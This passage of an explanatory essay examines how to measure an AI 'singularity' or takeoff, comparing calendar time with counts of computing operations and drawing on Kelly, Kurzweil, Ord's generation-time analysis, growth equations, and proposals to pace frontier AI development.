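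Hutter compares his virtual world with a black hole, but with the roles reversed. An astronaut who falls into a black hole reaches the centre in a finite time by their own watch, while a distant observer never sees them cross the edge. In Hutter's world, the insiders have endless time, while outsiders see it end after a finite time.

### Kelly's objection

Kevin Kelly, a technology writer, argues in The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near* that an exponential curve has no special point. If a quantity grows as f(t) = eʳᵗ, then over the next h years it grows by a factor of

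f(t + h)/f(t) = eʳʰ,

which doesn't depend on t. Someone in 1800 who drew the curve up to that year would have seen it turn almost vertical in 1800. Someone in 3006 would see the same thing in 3006. Kelly therefore calls the singularity a mirage that moves along with the observer.

He was arguing against Ray Kurzweil, the inventor who popularised the term "singularity". One of Kurzweil's charts used logarithmic scales both for the time between major events and for how long ago they happened. The journalist Kevin Drum extended the chart's straight line to the present, which implied that the singularity was already happening. In *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, Kurzweil (2006) replied that such a line can't validly be extended, and that a forecast needs a linear scale for time.

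He agreed that exponential growth looks the same at every point on the curve, but argued that its consequences differ. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, grew from 10,000 to 80,000 nodes, only a few thousand scientists cared. Ten years later, the growth from 10 million to 80 million nodes looked the same on a chart but changed the world.

Kelly's objection rules out finding a threshold from the steepness of the curve, but it doesn't rule out a threshold in operations. People in 1800 and 3006 would agree about whether the Earth had reached 1 oklo in 2026. Kurzweil still has to explain why one level matters more than another. An obvious comparison for the internet is the number of people who might use it, and for AI it is the total computing power of human brains. Kurzweil puts one brain at 10¹⁶ operations per second, and at that value AI chips would match all human brains in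 about 2034. That is about eleven years before 2045, by which time he predicted in his 2005 book that humans and computers would have essentially merged (Fortune, 2026).

Yudkowsky's series isn't exponential on the calendar, so Kelly's objection doesn't apply there. If one doubling takes D years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the time from the start of that doubling to the end of the series is

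D + D/2 + D/4 + … = 2D.

An outsider who finds that the current doubling will take six months can calculate that infinite speed is a year away. For insiders every doubling takes two years, so their curve is exponential, and they can't tell from its shape how far along they are.

Kelly also claims that people can't perceive such a transition while they are in it. The Technium illustrates this with a joke about cavemen, one of whom tries to convince the others that they have started talking. OpenAI's chief executive made a similar argument in June 2025. Altman, in *The Gentle Singularity*, wrote that "From a relativistic perspective, the singularity happens bit by bit", and that exponential progress looks vertical ahead and flat behind. (The term is a metaphor, since physical relativity has nothing to do with it.)

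By July 2026, Altman was saying on a podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity". *Sam Altman says we’re ‘in the singularity’ with AI* (Riemer and Peter, 2026) disputes this. Someone at any point on an exponential curve could make the same claim, so the curve can't settle the argument. On the measures of computation used so far, Altman's claim was early, because AI chips were still far below both 1 oklo and the computing power of all human brains.

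### Agreeing on the count

Some definitions of the singularity depend on the observer by design. Vinge described the break from "the human point of view". Kurzweil, in a book excerpt at The Kurzweil Library, describes growth that remains finite but seems to rupture history from "the perspective of unenhanced biological humanity". An enhanced human might see no break.

A count of operations doesn't depend on the observer, and neither does the ratio of machine to brain computing power, because both rates are measured against the same clock. But two observers who agree on the count can still have very different opportunities to act. Suppose a warning goes out 4.3 × 10³¹ operations before the world reaches some dangerous total. The table compares a human with an upload running a thousand times as fast, in the world with a thousand times today's computation.

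| Measurement | Human | Upload |
|---|---|---|
| Operations between warning and threshold | 4.3 × 10³¹ | 4.3 × 10³¹ |
| World's FLOP per second of the observer's own time | 8.1 × 10²⁷ | 8.1 × 10²⁴ |
| Observer's own time between warning and threshold | 88 minutes | 61 days |

A committee of uploads could debate the warning for a subjective month and still have time to act, while a human committee might not have time to meet. The uploads would have this advantage only for work that speeds up with them. If preventing the danger required a spare part that took a day to deliver, the part would arrive too late for either committee.

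## Toby Ord's generation time and the case for the clock

Speed becomes infinite in Yudkowsky's series because each doubling takes half as long as the one before. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, examined whether real improvements could keep arriving faster in this way and concluded that this is harder than most models imply. Each round of AI improving AI takes some clock time, and that time would have to shrink towards zero. In what follows, "singularity" has only its mathematical meaning.

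### When growth becomes infinite

Models of self-improving AI often start from the equation

dA/dt = kAʳ,

where A is some measure of AI capability, k is a constant, and r determines how strongly capability speeds up further progress. If r is 0, A grows in a straight line, and if r is 1, it grows exponentially. If r is greater than 1, A becomes infinite at

t* = 1 / ((r − 1) k A₀^(r − 1)),

where A₀ is its starting value. With A₀ equal to 1 and k equal to 1 per year, the singularity is one year away when r is 2, ten years away when r is 1.1 and a hundred years away when r is 1.01. Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field expects A to reach infinity. Modellers use the equation for the period before some limit takes over.

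Growth economics gives a reason r might exceed 1. Suppose a fixed stock of chips does research labour in proportion to A, the efficiency of AI software. The rate of progress is then proportional to the product of that labour raised to the power λ and A raised to the power 1 − β. λ is below 1 if researchers get in each other's way, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Adding the exponents gives r = 1 + λ − β, so there is a singularity if λ is larger than β. Davidson estimates that each doubling of cumulative research brings 1.25 doublings in efficiency. If λ is 1, this implies that β is 0.8 and r is 1.2.

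A power of A is only one possible form. In general,

dA/dt = f(A).

A small gain dA takes a time of dA/f(A), so the time needed to reach infinity is

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to ∞.

If this integral converges to a finite number, there is a singularity at t*. If it diverges, there isn't. (f must also stay positive, or growth would stop.)

Ord's example of growth without a singularity is f(A) = A log A. The integral of 1/(A log A) is log log A, which rises extremely slowly but has no upper limit. The solution is

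A(t) = A₀^(eᵗ).

If A starts at 10, it is about 500 after one unit of time, 25 million after two and 10²⁰ after three. A eventually overtakes every exponential but is finite at every date. Ord suggests that A could grow this way if it is the number of AI researchers and each contributes in proportion to the logarithm of that number, because they learn a little from one another. Kurzweil preferred the same equation in 2003 because he found it hard to see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge.

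In models with continuous growth, though, only a narrow range of functions gives super-exponential growth (faster than any exponential) without a singularity. Squaring the logarithm, to give A(log A)², is enough to produce one.

### Rounds that take time

These equations assume that every small gain immediately starts producing further gains. In practice, developers have to design, train and test a model before it can help with the next one. Ord calls the duration of one round the *generation time*, by analogy with populations and epidemics. He compares the process to a microphone that picks up its own speaker. If they are 30 metres apart, sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel between them, so the volume rises in steps, about ten per second.

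If Tₙ is the length of the nth round, a singularity requires the sum T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … to be finite and capability to grow without bound as the rounds continue. If every round lasts at least a day, only a finite number fit before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so capability is still finite on that date, however large the gains per round.

Suppose capability starts at 2. With fixed rounds, each round takes three months and squares the capability, so the gains keep getting larger. With halving rounds, each round only doubles the capability, but the first takes three months and every later one takes half as long as the one before.

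| Rounds completed | Months elapsed, fixed rounds | Capability, fixed rounds | Months elapsed, halving rounds | Capability, halving rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 6 | 16 | 4.5 | 8 |
| 3 | 9 | 256 | 5.25 | 16 |
| 4 | 12 | 65,536 | 5.63 | 32 |
| 8 | 24 | 10⁷⁷ | 5.98 | 512 |

The halving rounds add up to six months, so capability becomes infinite by then. The fixed rounds never produce a singularity, even though their capability after two years is a 78-digit number. With halving rounds, capability would become infinite even if each round added only 1 to it. But the 24th round would have to take less than a second, which is hard to imagine for any process that includes training a model.

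Doubling times are the same in both cases, so they can't be used to tell the two apart. Averaged over each round, capability doubles every 3 months, then every 1.5, then every 0.75. The fixed rounds just contain more and more of these doublings. Ord therefore thinks generation time needs separate tracking, and suggests that governments might require leading companies to report it for pretraining and for the reinforcement learning that follows.

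Even good data on generation times might not show whether a singularity is approaching. If the rounds last 3/n months (3, 1.5, 1, 0.75 and so on), their sum is infinite and there is no singularity. If they last 3/n^1.01 months, they add up to about 25 years and there is a singularity. Yet the first million rounds take 43 months on the first schedule and 40 months on the second. Ord concludes more generally that, without strong assumptions about the form of growth, measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an approaching singularity.

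### What a count of operations leaves out

Suppose that every round, fixed or halving, takes 10²⁷ FLOP. On a chart of capability against total computation, the halving rounds produce an ordinary exponential that doubles every 10²⁷ FLOP, while the fixed rounds produce a far steeper curve. Neither curve becomes infinite at a finite amount of computation. Someone who had only this chart would wrongly pick the fixed rounds as the ones that lead to a singularity, because their curve is steeper.

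As in Yudkowsky's series, each round takes half as long as the last because the computers get faster, so the total number of operations also becomes infinite, here at six months.

The result is different if the rounds shorten because of better software. Suppose the computers run at a constant speed and each round needs half as many operations as the last. The total is then 10²⁷ + 5 × 10²⁶ + …, or 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and the singularity appears at that point on the chart, because the number of operations is proportional to the time elapsed. On a chart of effective compute, the singularity disappears again, because the software is twice as efficient each round and every round still takes 10²⁷ *effective* FLOP.

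The growth equation gives the same result. If the world performs effective operations at a rate proportional to A, the gain per operation is kAʳ divided by A, which lowers the exponent by one. Davidson's exponent of 1.2 becomes 0.2. Capability then reaches infinity in finite calendar time but grows only as the 1.25th power of effective operations. There would be a singularity in effective operations only if r were above 2.

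A count of physical computation can also miss an acceleration much milder than a singularity. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* quotes a report on research at Anthropic in which METR found that progress accelerated in late 2025, and that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. The finding relies on unpublished data and on Anthropic's own measure of capability, so outsiders can't check it. If it is right, forecasters who tracked only training compute would not have seen the change.

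### Changing the measure of intelligence

Ord also asked how much depends on the way a forecaster measures intelligence. The choice of measure strongly affects whether growth is super-exponential. If A grows as exp(t²), it overtakes every exponential, but its logarithm grows only as t². In chess, an Elo rating is the logarithm of a player's strength, where the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds of winning. If programs gain the same number of Elo points every year, their odds against a fixed opponent therefore grow exponentially.

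The philosophers Nick Bostrom and David Thorstad may disagree for the same reason. According to a *Summary* of Thorstad's *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, Bostrom assumed that the intelligence of AI systems had been doubling every 18 months, based on trends in hardware and software. Thorstad objected that exponential improvements in hardware had brought less than linear gains in intelligence. Both descriptions could fit the same systems if Bostrom was measuring what goes into them and Thorstad was measuring what they can do.

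A singularity depends much less on how capability is measured. When a quantity becomes infinite, its logarithm becomes infinite at the same moment, so a forecaster looking for a singularity in computing power would get the same answer from FLOP/s as from orders of magnitude. But replacing calendar time with a count of operations changes the horizontal axis of the chart rather than the vertical axis, where capability is plotted, and the halving rounds show that this can remove a singularity.

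The vertical axis has exceptions too, because some measures can become infinite while others reach a ceiling. If a machine stops making mistakes, its average time between failures becomes infinite, but its reliability only reaches 100%. Ord warns that METR's time horizon behaves somewhat like time between failures. An AI agent with an infinite horizon would be perfectly reliable at the kind of routine computer work in METR's tests, but it could still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning. He also doubts that longer horizons would quickly shorten generation times, since the horizon measures how long a task an agent can manage, not how fast it works.

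Effective compute may have the same weakness. Much recent progress has come from training on problems whose answers a program can check. Ord thinks performance might level off, even with unlimited compute, on tasks where nothing can grade the output cleanly. Davidson's gap has a definite end only if some finite amount of effective compute is enough for every cognitive task. If performance does level off as Ord describes, AI could pass any effective compute threshold and still be worse than people at some cognitive tasks.

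### Processes tied to the clock

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can fall arbitrarily close to zero. Replacing extreme ultraviolet lithography, the method that prints the finest patterns on chips, would take decades. Designing a better pretraining process takes months. An AI agent can rewrite the software around its own model in seconds, but he expects those gains to run out soon unless the model itself changes.

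If generation time stops falling at some minimum and each round multiplies capability by the same factor, growth becomes exponential again, though much faster than before. Ord therefore expects progress during an explosion to speed up as machines replace people in the loop, then continue at a constant, very high growth rate, and finally flatten as capability approaches a limit.

Other delays matter for how quickly AI changes the world, or for how well people can prepare.

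| Process | Usual duration | Effect of more computation |
|---|---|---|
| Training a large model | Weeks to months | Shortens it, if the work can be split among more chips |
| Building a chip factory | Several years | Speeds up design more than construction |
| Finding out whether a drug improves five-year survival | At least five years | Shortens it only if a quicker test is a good substitute |
| Passing the EU's AI Act, from proposal to entry into force | Over three years | Speeds up drafting more than negotiation |
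| Public debate about a new technology | Months to decades | Speeds up research but not people's thinking |

Training is the step least tied to calendar time. However, Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that each tenfold increase in compute lengthens the time between starting a project and releasing a product. If so, larger projects would tend to lengthen the rounds while better AI shortened them.

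Adoption may be the slowest process of all. AI Snake Oil's *AI as Normal Technology* argues that AI methods, the applications built on them and their adoption advance on different timescales, and that transformative effects on society will take decades. If that is right, AI could pass a takeoff threshold measured in computation long before most people noticed any change.

Politics may be too slow in the opposite situation. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to greet another tree. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* expects an explosion to bring problems far faster than human institutions are designed to handle, leaving no time for extended deliberation or slow trial and error.

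### An extra year or two

People who want to steer AI usually say how much time they need. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of a disaster, if developers used it to work on alignment. He also wanted more time for public deliberation. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying that "passing laws can take time", which is why he asked companies to agree on standards in the meantime.

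Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, not one or two. He and Amodei disagree about the length, but both measure it in years because people will do much of the safety work, or at least have to check it. Their choice of unit is therefore little evidence about whether AI progress itself follows the calendar. If AI systems took over safety research as well, the computation available to them might matter more than the number of months.

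Even proposals to restrict computation tend to describe their benefits in calendar time. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, estimate that a 15% cap on compute for capabilities research, starting in January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* suggests a hard cap on research compute for sudden dangers and a progressive tax for harms that society needs time to adapt to. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, define pacing as moderating when developers build AIs above a given level of capability.

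One proposal would put a minimum generation time into law. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called for speed limits to keep AI systems from building their own successors without people involved. He suggested a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days during which a company couldn't use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. If the rule covered every round, it would make a singularity impossible, but progress could still be very fast. A tenfold gain every 90 days would multiply capability by about 10,000 in a year, which matches Davidson's best guess for the whole gap.

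Such a rule would make little sense if it were measured in computing operations. A company with a thousand times as much computing power could perform 90 days' worth of today's operations in about two hours, so its evaluators would have only that long to examine the model.

Lifland estimates that a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, applied to every improvement from January 2027, would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. The 14-day period that Anthropic is trying out would delay them by about two and four weeks, respectively. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that the company has also postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Lifland estimates that a six-week pretraining delay sets back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days,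 though he considers this estimate slightly too low. Research continues during such a delay, and the delay happens only once, whereas a waiting period recurs with every new model.

### Technological progress per calendar year

Ajeya Cotra, an AI safety researcher, proposed a way to judge takeoff that still uses calendar time but doesn't require a definition of superintelligence. In a post on Planned Obsolescence, her baseline is the average rate of progress over about the past 20 years in physical technologies such as batteries, materials, robots and spacecraft. She then supposes that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of the scientists and engineers in those fields, and asks how many years of progress at the old rate each calendar year would bring.

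On the fast view of takeoff, AI first improves itself for some months while physical technology hardly changes. It then produces centuries' worth of inventions in months, weeks or days. On the slow view, AI must also automate physical work before progress can accelerate, but the world still becomes unrecognisable within a few years. Cotra suspects many people who worry less about AI expect only a modest speed-up, or none.

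For an established technology, the calculation is simple. If the price of batteries has been falling by 10% a year and then falls by 65% in one year, that year contains ten years of progress at the earlier rate. For a technology with no past trend, such as a molecular assembler, someone has to guess how long people would have needed to invent it. AI 2027's estimates of human-only research time have the same difficulty. On the fast view, the measure would also give little warning, because it would stay low until AI was far beyond human ability.

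Calendar time captures a danger that a search for singularities would miss. Ord points out that if AI research ran ten times as fast, the curve would keep its shape, with no singularity and perhaps no super-exponential growth. People would still have to deal with a decade of AI progress every year. Cotra similarly argues that slowing down could give society a year or two to absorb technology from 2100 before technology from 2200 arrived.

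### What a pause changes

A defender of measuring in computation can reply that a pause changes the date of a threshold but not how much more effective compute is needed to reach it. If AI is four orders of magnitude of effective compute away from some capability and everyone stops for two years, it is still four orders of magnitude away. The compute estimate therefore stays useful whatever governments decide, even though every forecast date has to change.

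The growth equation supports this. When AI does all the research, the rate of progress at each level of capability is proportional to C^λ, where C is computing power. Cutting C slows every step by the same factor without changing their order. *How slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute* estimates that a company with a tenth of the research compute would take about six times as long to go through takeoff, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8, using effective training compute as the measure of capability. In the simple equation, a sixfold slowdown corresponds to a λ of about 0.78. Similarly, in Whitfill and colleagues' model, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

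The distance to the threshold stays fixed only if the pause stops everything. If the pause covers only training compute and algorithms keep improving threefold a year, a distance of a factor of 10⁴ in physical FLOP shrinks to about 1,100 in two years. Chips may also accumulate during the pause. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* argues that a restriction leads to rapid progress later if it ends suddenly and developers can largely catch up with where they would have been. If computing power kept doubling every nine months, developers would have about six times as much after two years, so the pause would delay the threshold by less than two years.

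The reply also leaves out the purpose of the added time. Amodei wants a year or two so that researchers can learn to align AI before it becomes more dangerous. If they succeed, crossing the threshold will be much safer, even though the number of operations needed to reach it hasn't changed.

The case for measuring in computation is stronger when comparing who is ahead. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) argues that the American advantage over China is about nine times as much AI computing power, not a few months of research. If both countries' computing power doubled every nine months, China would need about two and a half years to reach the present American total. If both slowed to a doubling every 18 months, China would need almost five years, although the ratio would still be nine to one.
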